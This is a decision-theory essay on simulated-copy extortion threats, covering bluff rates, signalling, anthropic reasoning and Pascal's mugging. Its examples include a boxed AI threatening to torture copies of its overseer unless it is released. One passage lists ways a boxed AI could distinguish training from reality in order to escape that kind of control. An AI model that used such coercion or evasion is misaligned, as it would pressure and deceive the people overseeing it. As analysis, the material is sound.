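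Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023), in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, instead give the receiver a tiny amount of information of its own. With two possible truths, the sender's best equilibrium survives this only if it reveals nothing or sometimes reveals one of the truths completely. The think tank's equilibrium meets this condition because it recommends reform 1 only when reform 1 is good. In a similar example, where the sender can get a payoff of 3, they add a policy that the sender likes least and that the receiver would choose if it were at least 80% sure of one of the truths. The sender can then no longer get 3, but they construct a robust equilibrium in which it gets 2.

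The equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the messages has none of these weaknesses. Steg and colleagues prove that it persists under any small change in the sender's preferences, because the receiver isn't paying attention. A target that ignores a free threat is therefore in a stable position, but this depends on the threat being entirely free, and most people who lie lose something by it.

### The bluff rate when lying costs a little

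Economists have mostly studied two extremes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that one tradition assumes senders can withhold information but cannot lie, while the other assumes they can say anything at no cost. A threat about simulated copies is close to the second, but a bluffer may be slightly reluctant to lie or run a small risk of being found out. Let *k* be the cost of making a false claim, and suppose that a true one is free. Let *b*, the *bluff rate*, be the proportion of threateners without a genuine threat who claim to have one. Those who have a genuine threat always make the claim.

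By Bayes' rule, the target's credence after hearing the claim is

*q* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose the prior share is below the compliance threshold, so that the target would refuse if every threatener made the claim. Then neither universal bluffing nor complete honesty can last. If everyone bluffed, the target would always refuse, and the bluffers would lose *k* for nothing and stop. If nobody bluffed, the target would believe every claim and give in, and a threatener could gain *G* for the price of one lie. The only stable arrangement is for just enough threateners to bluff that the target is indifferent between giving in and refusing, which happens when *q* equals *q\**. Solving for *b* gives

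*b* = *p*(1 − *q\**) / ((1 − *p*)*q\**)

With *p* = 0.02 and *q\** = 0.1, this is 0.018/0.098, or about 0.18. Out of 1,000 possible threateners, 20 make the claim truthfully and 180 of the other 980 make it falsely, so nine in ten of the 200 claims are false.

The target, for its part, must give in just often enough to keep the bluffers indifferent too. A bluff gains *xG* on average and costs *k*, so the chance of compliance is

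*x* = *k*/*G*

If the prize is worth 100 and telling a lie subtracts 1 from the bluffer's payoff, the target gives in one time in a hundred. Dave doesn't have to draw lots to decide. Barton recalls game theorist John Harsanyi's reading of mixed strategies, in which each person makes a definite choice for small private reasons and only looks random to others. On that reading, one keeper in a hundred is nervous enough to open the box, and the 180 bluffers are the ones who mind lying least.

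A larger threatened harm lowers *q\**, which raises the bluff rate. But the harm does not appear in *k*/*G*, so as long as *q\** stays above *p*, the target gives in no more often than before, because the extra bluffing exactly offsets the target's greater fear. A bigger prize makes the target give in less often, because a bluffer with more to win will bluff at a lower chance of success.

| Target's situation | *p* | *q\** | Bluff rate | Share of claims that are false | Chance of giving in |
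|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, harm 9 times the cost of giving in | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 90% | *k*/*G* |
| The same, but very few threateners can simulate a human | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 90% | *k*/*G* |
| Human, harm equal to the cost of giving in | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 50% | *k*/*G* |
| Human, harm 99 times the cost of giving in | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 98% | 1 |
| AI whose software the threatener has, harm 4 times the cost | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 80% | *k*/*G* |

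In the first two rows, the prior share falls twentyfold but the share of false claims does not change. While bluffing is limited in this way, the share of false claims is 1 − *q\**, which depends only on what the target stands to lose. A target in a world with fewer capable threateners hears fewer claims but has no more reason to doubt each one, because bluffers hold back. They know that a sceptical target would refuse if too many of them tried.

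The fourth row shows when the arrangement stops working. If the harm is more than 49 times the cost of giving in, the threshold falls below the prior share of 0.02, and the target should give in even if every threatener's claim is equally likely to be a lie. Everyone then bluffs, as long as the prize is worth more than *k*. For an AI whose software the threatener has copied, the prior share is about 0.1, so this happens when the harm exceeds 9 times the cost.

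All these figures assume that a genuine threat involves many copies and that a bluffer runs none. If a genuine threat involves only one copy, then with a harm of 9 and a cost of 1 the threshold is 0.2, and the bluff rate for a prior share of 0.02 falls to about 0.08.

When the prior share is below the threshold, a genuine threatener expects to gain only *xG* from the claim, and *xG* equals *k*. With a prize of 100, a lie costing 1 and copies costing 5 to run, the claim would bring in 1, so no threatener would run copies just to make it. The only genuine threateners are still those that had some other reason to run copies. The prior share of 0.02 rests on that assumption, which still holds when lying has a small cost.

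As *k* approaches zero, the chance that the target gives in also approaches zero, while the bluff rate stays at 0.18. When *k* is exactly zero, the bluff rate could be anything from 0.18 to 1, and the target always refuses.

The threatener would do far better if it could commit to bluffing only some of the time. Suppose a trusted third party saw whether each threat was genuine and passed on every true claim and just under 18% of the false ones. The target's credence in each claim it received would then be slightly above 0.1, and it would give in to all of them. Almost 200 of the 1,000 threateners would get their way, instead of about 2 when a lie costs 1 and none when lying is free. Lipnowski and Ravid, whose senders can lie for free, call a sender's gain from binding itself this way the value of commitment. A lone threatener at a text terminal can't get this gain, because it would always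 be tempted to add one more bluff.

### The comparison with poker

A poker player who bets on the last round is in effect claiming to have a strong hand, and game theory gives a similar rule for how often that claim should be false. Suppose the pot is 100 and the player bets another 100, with a hand that is either sure to win or sure to lose. An opponent who calls risks 100 to win 200, so calling pays if more than a third of these bets are bluffs. The player should bluff once for every two bets with a strong hand. The opponent should fold half the time, because a bluff then wins 100 as often as it loses 100.

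In poker, as with the threat, each side mixes its choices so that the other is indifferent between its options. If the threatener lost *k* only when the target refused, as a poker player loses the bet only when called, the target's chance of giving in would be *k*/(*G* + *k*). This has the same form as the opponent's chance of folding and is almost equal to *k*/*G* when *k* is small. But the poker player makes one false bet for every two true ones, while the threatener in the main example makes nine false claims for every true one.

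Most of that gap exists because a threatener can make a bigger threat without risking more. A poker player can put more pressure on the opponent only by betting more, so a bluffer loses more if the opponent calls. Even an enormous bet can be a bluff no more than half the time. A threatener can raise the harm from an hour of pain to a thousand years by typing a different number, and the rules set no limit on that number.

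Poker players with strong hands also want the opponent to call. A threatener with a genuine threat does not want the target to refuse, because it would then gain nothing and have to spend resources on punishment. A poker player therefore bluffs about whether a call would be welcome, while a threatener bluffs about whether a refusal would have consequences.

When a poker player calls, both players see the cards, but an original that refuses the threat sees nothing of what happens to the copies. The threatener faces no automatic penalty for a failed bluff, and the target cannot build up a record of how often such claims were true. Poker players also know the composition of the deck, so they can calculate how often a strong hand will turn up, whereas the 0.02 in the threat is the product of three guesses. Finally, a poker player knows which seat they are in, while the target has to decide without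 knowing whether it is one of the copies.

### What a threatener could offer as proof

A threatener with real copies would like to do something that a bluffer would not. The economist Michael Spence explained in the early 1970s how this can work in the job market. A *costly signal* is an act that is informative because it is harder for a pretender than for an honest sender. Suppose that getting the better-paid job at Rayco is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability, and that the effort of earning a difficult qualification is a loss of 1 to an able Sally and 3 to a less able one. Only the able Sally will earn it, so Rayco can rely on the certificate as evidence of ability, even if the course taught her nothing. If the loss were 1 for both, both would earn it and Rayco would learn nothing about her ability.

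Sobel (2007), in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, distinguishes costly signals and cheap talk from verifiable information, where the messages available to the sender depend on the truth. Some of what a threatener might offer is closer to verifiable information. For example, a threatener who knows nothing about Dave's childhood can't recite it.

The threatener could recite a memory that the target has never told anyone. Because a copy would need the target's memories, this is evidence that the threatener can make one, but it is weak evidence. The threatener may have found the memory in old emails or a diary, or guessed at an embarrassment that most people share, and a convincing copy would need far more than a few memories. Even a threatener with a complete record of the target's mind might not have run it, so a recited memory gives the target no reason to think that a copy is running or that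 anyone would hurt the copy.

The prior share of 0.02 was the product of 0.2 for ability, 0.2 for actually running the copies and 0.5 for hurting them. If the target became certain of the threatener's ability, the first factor would rise to 1 and the share to 0.1. No proof of ability could raise it further, because the other two factors would stay the same. If the target had begun by thinking that only one threatener in a hundred could simulate a human being, the share would rise from 0.001 to 0.1. With a harm of 9 and a cost of 1, a share of 0.1 is exactly at the compliance threshold, so a proof of ability could help a threatener a lot if the target is human, but it would not help at all against an AI that already knows its software has been stolen.

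The threatener could predict the target's next sentence. It could send the prediction encrypted and provide the key after the target has spoken, so the target can't read the prediction and say something else. Suppose a threatener that can simulate the target predicts correctly 95% of the time. If the sentence is obvious, such as a demand for proof, a threatener that can't simulate the target might be right 40% of the time. A correct prediction then raises the target's credence in the threatener's ability from 0.2 to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.32), or about 0.37, and the prior share to about 0.04. If the sentence is so odd that a threatener without the ability would predict it only 1% of the time, the credence rises to about 0.96 and the prior share to just under 0.1.

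The calculation makes the threatener's claim look more credible than it should, because it treats predicting a person and simulating one as the same ability. A correct prediction shows that the threatener has a good model of the target, but not that the model is a copy of the target or has any experiences. An old friend can finish someone's sentences, and a language model trained on that person's letters might do it more reliably, without anyone supposing that either contains a second person who could suffer.

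A prediction may still frighten the target, for a reason the prior share does not capture, if the threatener could only have made it by running copies. In that case copies have existed, and they may be hearing the same claim. The target is then more likely to be a copy with nothing to surrender, which lowers its expected loss from giving in, as in the earlier example of a bluffer that runs copies but does not intend to hurt them. So whether the prediction needed a conscious copy matters more to the target than how accurate it was.

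The threatener could show that it has enough hardware to run the simulated copies, or solve a puzzle that the target knows takes a lot of computing. Either is some evidence of ability, because a threatener without the hardware can't run the copies. But the hardware could be running something else, and computing used on the puzzle isn't being used on copies.

As a costly signal, it may even work backwards. A threatener that is already running millions of copies has less computing to spare than a bluffer whose machines are idle, so the display costs the honest threatener more. Barton notes that when the sender's preferences are the same whatever the truth, destroying money in public cannot raise the payoff it gets in equilibrium. The threat shows why. If a display costs 5 to everyone and the prize is worth 100, then the target's chance of giving in after seeing it cannot stay above 5%, or every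 bluffer would put on the display as well and the target would stop believing it. At 5% the display brings in exactly what it costs. (Barton finds that burning money *can* help a sender that dislikes lying.)

| What the threatener offers | It can make the copies | It is running them | It will hurt those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private memories | Weak support | None | None |
| A correct, unlikely prediction | Strong support for a good model of the target, weaker for a conscious copy | Some, if only a running copy could have made it | None |
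| Visible computing power | Some support | Very weak | None |

The last column is empty because it concerns what the threatener will do later, when it has nothing left to gain. Ordinary extortionists can offer evidence about that. Someone who demands protection money can burn down one shop, and the other shopkeepers will learn that he is willing to do it, because a man who only talks would not risk prison. A threatener who claims to run simulations could also hurt somebody the target can observe, which would tell the target something about its character. But that victim would have to be outside the simulation, so the target would be no surer that anyone was inside it.

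## Weighing the claim when the hearer might be one of the copies

The estimates so far are based on counting claims. If 20 claims out of 200 are genuine, a target that hears a claim should give it a credence of 0.1. But a bluff with no copies has one hearer, the original, while a genuine threat with N copies has N + 1. A target that counts hearers instead of claims can get a very different credence.

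Suppose a million threateners each threaten a different person, but only one threat is genuine, and that threatener runs a million copies of its target. One claim in a million is genuine. But the copies hear the claim too, so there are two million hearers, and 1,000,001 of them, about half, face the genuine threat. With a compliance threshold of 0.1, a target should refuse if it counts claims but give in if it counts hearers.

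### What the principle of indifference covers

Elga's principle of indifference gives equal credence to being the original and to being each copy, so it might seem to favour counting hearers. He argues for it with a case in which researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, and both men wake with indistinguishable experiences. Elga wants to show that each man should have a credence of one half that he is Al. He adds the toss of a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and the researchers duplicate Al however it lands. In a further version, called Coma, the researchers let only one of the men wake and put the other into a coma. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate wakes if it lands tails.

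Before he went to sleep, Al knew that heads had a 10% chance. Elga argues that whoever wakes in Coma has learned nothing about the coin, because Al knew all along that somebody would wake up feeling exactly like this. His credence in heads should therefore still be 10%. He also knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Let *a* be the credence he would have given to being Al if both men had woken. For heads to keep its 10%,

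0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1

and the only solution is *a* = 1/2.

The man who wakes may object that he remembers being Al. Elga replies that Al could have predicted the night before that whoever woke would have those memories. If they were good evidence, whoever woke would be justified in concluding that he was Al, yet nine times in ten he would be the duplicate.

In all these cases Al knows that the researchers will make a duplicate and is unsure only which man he is. A threat is more like a case in which the coin decides *whether* they make one. Elga's principle does not cover that case, because it applies only within a single possible world.

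Elga retells a story by the philosopher Hartry Field about a maintenance man dusting some brains in vats. The man reads the label on the program that feeds the brains their experiences and learns that it is about a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. Elga agrees that he should wonder whether he is one of the brains, and that he should be confident he is if there are very many of them. Dave's case differs because he has only heard about his copies from a speaker that wants something from him, while the maintenance man has seen the vats.

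### If the argument for indifference fails

Azhar and colleagues reject the step in which the man who wakes in Coma learns nothing about the coin, because he learns that he is Al if and only if it landed heads. Suppose he would have been 99% sure of being Al if both men had woken. Waking in Coma should then raise his credence in heads from 10% to 0.099/(0.099 + 0.009), or about 92%. If he puts 92% into Elga's equation instead of 10%, he gets back the 99% he started with. The same is true of any starting credence, so Elga's argument yields one half only for someone who began with one half. Elga replied by email that the disputed step could be a premise that is appealing in its own right. Azhar and colleagues agreed that this would remove the circularity, but they did not find the premise appealing.

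If they are right, logic alone does not rule out Dr. Evil thinking he is probably the original. Suppose he fully believes the letter but is 99% sure that he is not Dup. If he loses 9 by refusing as Dup and 1 by giving in as the original, refusing has an expected loss of 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 and giving in has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so he should refuse. But he would still need a reason to be 99% sure, and Azhar and colleagues see none.

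Weatherson objects on different grounds, by distinguishing *risk* from *uncertainty*. A roulette player faces risk, because she does not know where the ball will land but has good grounds for giving each slot an equal chance. A nuclear attack on an American city this century is a matter of uncertainty, because nobody has comparable grounds for putting a number on it. Weatherson thinks that Al faces uncertainty about who he is, so Al can treat the two possibilities alike without giving each exactly one half. He might, for example, have a credence in each that covers the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8.

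On this view, Al's new evidence makes the coin toss uncertain as well. Weatherson compares this to a case in which Mack rolls a die to choose which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows how he chooses but knows nothing about horses. At first, her credence that the die landed on 2 is one in six. Then she hears Mack celebrating and learns that the die landed on 2 only if horse 2 won. Her credence that horse 2 won was vague, so her credence about the die becomes vague too. In Coma, the coin is tied to Al's identity in the same way.

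A range of credences matters to a target only when it straddles the threshold. If Dr. Evil is certain that the letter is true and his credence in being Dup runs from 0.2 to 0.8, the whole range is above the 0.1 threshold and he should surrender. If his credence in the letter is only 0.3, his credence in being Dup runs from 0.06 to 0.24. Surrender is then better at some values and refusal at others, so he cannot decide by comparing expected losses.

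Weatherson also argues that indifference leads to paradox, and one of his cases involves the conflict between counting claims and counting hearers. Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him if it lands on 6. Otherwise he will release Odysseus, make two duplicates of him as he was when he came in, tell them the same story and roll once more for both. He will keep doubling the number of duplicates until a 6 comes up. Odysseus reasons that his chance of torture is one in six, because that is the chance of a 6 on the next roll. But if the game stops at the first roll, everyone who has heard the story is tortured. If it stops at the second, two out of three are, and at the third, four out of seven. Whenever it stops, more than half of the hearers are tortured.

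Odysseus cannot consistently accept both calculations. A believer in indifference can avoid the contradiction by denying that a chance above one half in every case implies a chance above one half overall. Weatherson considers this a serious drawback. The contradiction arises here because the game might never stop, even though the probability of that is zero.

Weatherson notes that on one theory of evidence, Dr. Evil may dismiss the threat. The theory counts everything a person knows as evidence, even when someone with the same experiences does not know it. If Dr. Evil knows that he is on the moon, he therefore has evidence that Dup lacks. Dup would be wrong to dismiss the threat, although neither man could tell whether he was the one entitled to. Weatherson does not base his argument on this theory, since Elga would reject it.

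### One example under three rules

These disputes are about how to divide credence among the people who exist if the threat is genuine. The target must also compare that world, which has 1,000,001 hearers, with the world where the threat is a bluff, which has one. Suppose a single threatener has a one in a million chance of being genuine, runs a million copies if it is, and makes the claim either way. Suppose also that this chance stays the same however many copies the threatener claims to have, although a target could reasonably lower it for larger claims.

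The most cautious rule is to update only on the fact that somebody made a claim. A bluffer and a genuine threatener would both have made it, so *q* stays at one in a million. But this rule can ignore good evidence. For example, a letter might have gone either to everybody in a town of 1,000,001 people or to one resident chosen at random, and the chance that it went to everybody is initially one in a million. A resident who gets the letter should raise his estimate to about 50%, because a letter sent to a single resident would almost certainly have gone to someone else. If he updated only on the fact that somebody got a letter, his estimate would stay at one in a million.

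The town's residents exist whatever the sender chose, and any of them might have received no letter. The copies exist only if the threat is genuine, so there could not have been a copy who never received the claim. The disagreement is about whether the target should still reason as a resident would.

Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) explains the two best-known answers with a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the arrangement but cannot tell which day it is. The puzzle is what credence she should give to heads when she wakes.

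The *self-indication assumption*, or SIA, tells her to reason as if she were a random pick from all the observers she might be, given what she knows. In practice she weights each world by the number of observers in her situation. There are three possible awakenings, one after heads and two after tails, and they count equally, so her credence in heads is a third. For a target, this rule multiplies the odds of a genuine threat by N + 1:

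*q* = (0.000001 × 1,000,001) / (0.000001 × 1,000,001 + 0.999999 × 1) ≈ 0.5

Armstrong names Briggs and Hitchcock among the philosophers who have argued for SIA. Arguments like theirs use a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to the person who takes them but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose Beauty bets £1.50 on tails at even odds on Sunday, and her credence in heads is still one half each time she wakes. She will then also accept an even £1 bet on heads at every awakening. If the coin lands heads, she loses £1.50 and wins £1. If it lands tails, she wins £1.50 and loses £1 at each of her two awakenings. Either way she loses 50p overall. With a credence of one third, she would have turned down the bets on heads.

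The main objection to SIA is that it favors large populations too strongly. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, physicists are about to test two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A presumptuous philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. A threatener can exploit the same reasoning by claiming more copies. Armstrong notes that SIA also breaks down when the expected number of observers is infinite. This would happen if a target assigned a credence of one half to 2 copies, a quarter to 4, an eighth to 8 and so on without end, since each possibility adds one to the expected number.

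Under the *self-sampling assumption*, or SSA, Beauty keeps the ordinary probability of each world and then reasons, within each world, as if she were a random member of some *reference class* of observers in it. If the class is just her own awakenings in the experiment, her credence in heads remains one half. Bostrom, who named both assumptions, has defended a version of SSA.

For a target, the result depends on who else is in the class. If it contains only people who hear the claim, a random member is certain to hear it whether the threat is genuine or a bluff, and *q* stays at one in a million. If the class also contains 1,000 people who do not hear the claim, the probability that a random member hears it is 1,000,001/1,001,001, or almost 1, if the threat is genuine, and 1/1,001 if it is a bluff. Hearing the claim therefore multiplies the odds by about 1,000, and *q* rises to about 0.001.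 The multiplier grows as the class includes more people who do not hear the claim, until it is almost as large as under SIA.

| Rule | *q* | With a harm of 9 and a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Update only on "a claim was made" | 0.000001 | Refuse |
| SSA, only those who hear the claim | 0.000001 | Refuse |
| SSA, with 1,000 others | 0.001 | Refuse |
| SSA, with 1,000,000 others | 0.33 | Give in |
| SSA, with 8 billion others | Just under 0.5 | Give in |
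| SIA | 0.5 | Give in |

The answer crosses the threshold of 0.1 when the class includes about 125,000 others. Dave should keep the box shut if he compares himself with the people in his street, and open it if he compares himself with a fair-sized town. He can't work out from the threat which comparison to make, and this is the main drawback of SSA. The choice of reference class also has odd effects when nobody has made copies. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* describes a game that lasts one round or two, depending on a fair coin toss, and a player who can see that this is the first round. If the reference class includes every round of the game, SSA gives the player a credence of only a third in a second round, because a random round from the longer game would be the first only half the time.

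The choice of rule matters even more at the prior share of 0.02 from the earlier examples. If every threatener that could bluff did so, a target that updates only on the claim would stay at 0.02 and refuse. Using SIA with a million copies, the same target would reach about 0.99995 and give in.

### Caring about the copies

Armstrong proposes to look for the right decision without first settling the probabilities. His *anthropic decision theory* uses the probability that an outsider would give to each world, what the agents care about, and the fact that identical agents in identical situations will decide alike. In his example, Beauty is offered a coupon at every awakening that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she adds up her gains and losses over all her awakenings, she should pay up to two thirds of a pound, as a believer in SIA would, because after tails she buys the coupon twice. If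 she cares about the average over her awakenings, she should pay no more than half a pound, as a believer in SSA would. Both calculations use an even chance of tails.

The same method works on the threat. Suppose the target chooses, before anyone could have copied it, what it and any copies will do. The outsider's probability of a genuine threat is one in a million. If they all refuse, the expected total loss is

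0.000001 × 1,000,000 × 9 = 9

and if they all give in, the original loses 1. A target that cares about each copy as much as about itself should therefore give in, even if it is almost certain that the threat is a bluff. It makes the same choice as a selfish target that follows SIA, but the factor of a million now comes from the number of victims. A target that cares about the average instead has an expected loss of about 0.000009 from refusing and nearly 1 from giving in, so it should refuse.

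Some targets would not care about either figure. Armstrong considers an agent devoted to a single cause, such as making paperclips, that gives no weight to anyone's welfare, including its own. If hurting a copy does not set back the cause, this agent should refuse however many copies the threatener runs. Armstrong finds that a selfish agent's bet in Beauty's case depends on what it counts as itself. It bets like a believer in SIA if it identifies with one particular body, and like a believer in SSA if it identifies with the only person who has its psychology or, when two people have it, with just one of them.

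Armstrong gives the same reply to the Dutch book argument. That argument depends on Beauty's losses on Monday and Tuesday mattering equally to the person choosing, which is natural if both come out of the same funds. Separate copies don't share funds, and the target also has to decide whether each copy cares what happens to the others.

A target must count the copies only once. If it used SIA to raise *q* to 0.5 and then added up the harm to a million copies, it would get an expected loss of 4.5 million from refusing, against 1 from giving in. But the expected number of copies is one, and the expected harm is 9. Armstrong observes that the number of copies can also enter through the choice of decision theory. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an act by its effects. Under *evidential decision theory*, it also counts what the act is evidence for, including how its copies will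 choose. An agent that combines SSA with evidential decision theory generally makes the same decisions as one that combines SIA with causal decision theory.

*When to take one box, when to take two* encounters this double count in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor simulates the player's thoughts. The player has an even chance of being the simulation, whose choice decides whether the closed box holds $1,000,000. Taking only the closed box loses him the $1,000 in the open one if he is the real player, and gains the real player $1,000,000 if he is the simulation. Causal decision theory puts the average gain at $499,500. Evidential decision theory puts it at nearly $999,000 when the predictor is almost always right, because it also counts what the other one, real or simulated, will do.

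The paper argues that it would be strange for the simulated player not to wish the real one well, since their thoughts are almost the same and he can never be sure that he isn't the real player. It also suggests that indifference may be incoherent. People change from minute to minute, so the simulated player's future self is also only someone extremely like him. If he didn't care about the real player, he would have no reason to care about his future self either.

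A copy that accepts this argument should want the original to keep its battlestation, or to keep the box shut. The copy usually has little power over this, because the original loses nothing when the copy surrenders a replica. If the copy treats its choice as also settling the original's, it should compare the harm to all the copies with everything the original would lose by giving in. In Dave's case, that includes the consequences of releasing an AI that threatens torture. The copy has more influence if the threatener is running it to predict the original. Its refusal may then show the threatener that the threat will fail, so a copy that cares about the original has a reason to refuse.

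### The speaker inside the simulation

One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that the AI inside each simulation repeats the threat but usually runs no simulations of its own, which affects how many of the threats are true.

Suppose the million threateners in the example are all AIs at terminals. Together with the AIs inside the simulations, they make the threat two million times. Only the one genuine threatener is telling the truth. The other 999,999 outside the simulations are bluffing, and the million simulated speakers have no copies of their own, so 1,999,999 of the two million statements are false.

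Dave may be in danger even though the AI in front of him is almost certainly not running copies of him. Half of the people who hear the threat are copies, and each of them hears it from a simulated AI whose statement is false. The AI outside the simulation will hurt them if they refuse. The only person who hears a true statement is the original target of the genuine threat, and he can refuse without being harmed. When Dave estimates *q*, he therefore has to ask whether copies are being run by whoever is responsible for the conversation, who may not be the AI he is talking to.

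Letting the simulated AIs run simulations only postpones the problem. If the outer AI runs ten copies of the conversation, and the AI in each of those runs ten more, only 11 of the 111 speakers are running copies. Ten of those 11 are themselves simulated, so their listeners hear the truth and are in danger anyway. A threatener could also nest the simulations singly, one inside another. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* studies a device of this kind. To keep the chain from running forever, the device has some chance, say 1%, of not starting the next simulation. At 1%, there are 99 simulations on average, and only the innermost conversation has none below it. Most speakers in such a chain would be telling the truth about running a copy, and most listeners would be copies.

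A threatener could also simulate people who have no original. *When to take one box, when to take two* sets aside the possibility that its player exists only in a simulation where there is no real money, but says this would be a major concern in reality. A simulated person with no original has no real box to open, which gives the target of a threat one more reason to give in.

### Whether a copy could tell

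If a good test could show a copy that it was a copy, the original could use the same test to learn that it was not. The copy would then lose nothing by complying, and the original could refuse.

A threatener needs copies that are more than roughly accurate. Weatherson imagines Dakota and 999 duplicates of her in a thousand cells, whose colours run from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green in steps so small that nobody could tell any cell from the next. If being unable to tell two cells apart were enough for equal credence, Dakota in her green cell would have to think it equally likely that she was in the red one, although she can see that her walls are not red. The natural fix is to require that two situations be indistinguishable from all the same situations, and neighbouring cells fail this test. A million copies of Dave in rooms that are visibly the wrong colour would therefore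 not count towards N for a Dave whose room is the right colour.

Even a very good copy of a human being would be imperfect. *When to take one box, when to take two* points out that quantum physics rules out copying a physical state exactly without disturbing it, and nobody knows how much of that detail matters to thought. A copy might choose differently from the original because an old memory happens to surface or its pencil breaks. But the copy cannot see what the original is doing, so it could not use such a difference to work out that it was a copy.

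The target might learn more by examining its surroundings. Some people hope to keep a powerful AI obedient by leaving it unsure whether it is in the real world or still in training. A critic of these plans lists ways in which such an AI could find out:

- The real world is the first place large enough to explain where the AI and the people running it came from, and it contains far more computing power than the AI itself. Experiments with, say, the flow of fluids could confirm this.
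- Real events react to what the AI does in ways that are hard to fake. If it traded brilliantly on a stock market, a day later there might be a billion trades by people responding to it.
- The laws of physics are simple, while a made-up world is full of arbitrary details. The source code of the game Minecraft is probably much more complicated than the laws of physics.

The AI could also guard against faked results. It could factor a huge number with the computing power that seemed available, then let the answer influence many of its later thoughts and actions, so that false factors would cause visible faults.

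However, as *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* notes, a software agent has only its stream of bits to go on. The critic accepts that deception is possible in principle, since someone with enough control over the AI's mind could give it the memory of a successful test without running the test. He thinks that keeping this up against a superintelligent AI would be prohibitively difficult. In the threats considered here, though, the more capable party may be the one running the simulation. A boxed AI that can copy Dave understands him better than people would understand a superintelligence. Dave has a short conversation in which to detect the deception, and Dr. Evil has ten minutes.

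The more a target can interact with, the harder it is to deceive. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each write a program that decides how much to give to a charity. They send the programs to a trusted third party, Cecile, who runs them in nested simulations. Each program receives only a list of numbers from the simulations below it, so if Cecile's computer is secure, neither program can determine whether its answer will lead to a real donation. If the programs had to make the payments through their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

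A check is worth making if a copy would be likely to fail it. In the example with a million copies, SIA gives the target an even chance of being a copy. If the original always passes the check and a copy passes only one time in a hundred, the target's credence in being a copy after passing is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 0.01. If the threatened harm is 9 and giving in loses the target 1, this changes its answer from giving in to refusing. A second check of the same kind may add much less, because a threatener that can fake one result can probably fake others. If the threatener can edit the target's memory of the result, it can make every copy remember passing, and the check is worthless.

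A software target can also ask how many minds its copies amount to. *When to take one box, when to take two* leaves open whether two computers running the same AI in identical surroundings produce two conscious beings or only one. If identical runs make a single being, a threat with a million exact copies has one hearer, just as a bluff does, so SIA does not favour it over a bluff. The threatener could try to avoid this by making each run slightly different, for example with a barely perceptible change of colour. The paper also leaves open whether such a change would turn one being into two.

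## Claims of very large numbers of copies, and rival claims

A bluffer can claim a billion copies as easily as a million. The larger number makes little difference to a selfish target that updates only on the fact that somebody made a claim, but a great deal to one that uses the self-indication assumption or cares about every copy as much as about itself.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, described the general problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars. He says that our world is a simulation and that, if he isn't paid, he will use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes tall. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

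Most people would ignore the stranger, but Yudkowsky worried about an AI that calculates the expected value of paying. Solomonoff induction, a standard way of setting prior probabilities, roughly halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to write it as a computer program. If the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits, its prior probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹. But a very short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so the number of victims adds almost nothing to the length of the story. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by 10⁻³⁰¹ still gives an enormous number of expected victims, so an AI that maximizes expected value should pay.

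*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, uses a promise instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would do so. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal finds this much less likely, since he doubts the man has the money. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal puts it at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal would lose one happy day and expect to gain 100, so he hands over the wallet.

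Pascal had a good defence when he lowered his credence as the offer grew. He gave up that defence when he agreed to a single credence for promises of every size before hearing how much was on offer.

Yudkowsky later pointed out that Bostrom's number is small enough for an ordinary prior to offset, because he would put the probability that a stranger has such powers below one in 10¹⁸. His own problem arises with numbers that can be described briefly but are too large for any such probability to offset, and a threatener can name either kind.

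### How fast the prior share has to fall

Let *p*(N) be the prior share for a claim of N copies, and suppose that every threatener without a genuine threat makes the same claim. Under the self-indication assumption, the N copies together get a weight of N × *p*(N). The original gets a weight of 1, since it exists whether or not the threat is genuine. So the odds that the target is a copy are N × *p*(N) to 1, and it should refuse as long as

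N × *p*(N) < *c*/*h*

where *c* and *h* are, as before, the cost of giving in and the harm of refusing. A target that adds up the harm to all the copies, instead of using the self-indication assumption, gets the same condition.

With a harm of 9 and a cost of 1, the limit is 1/9, or about 0.11. For the target to be safe against every number a threatener might name, its prior share has to fall at least as fast as N grows, and it must start low enough. Here are the odds of being a copy for three priors that all begin at 0.02:

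| Prior share | N = 100 | N = 1 million | N = 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 whatever N is | 2 | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 0.02 divided by the square root of N | 0.2 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 0.02 divided by N | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

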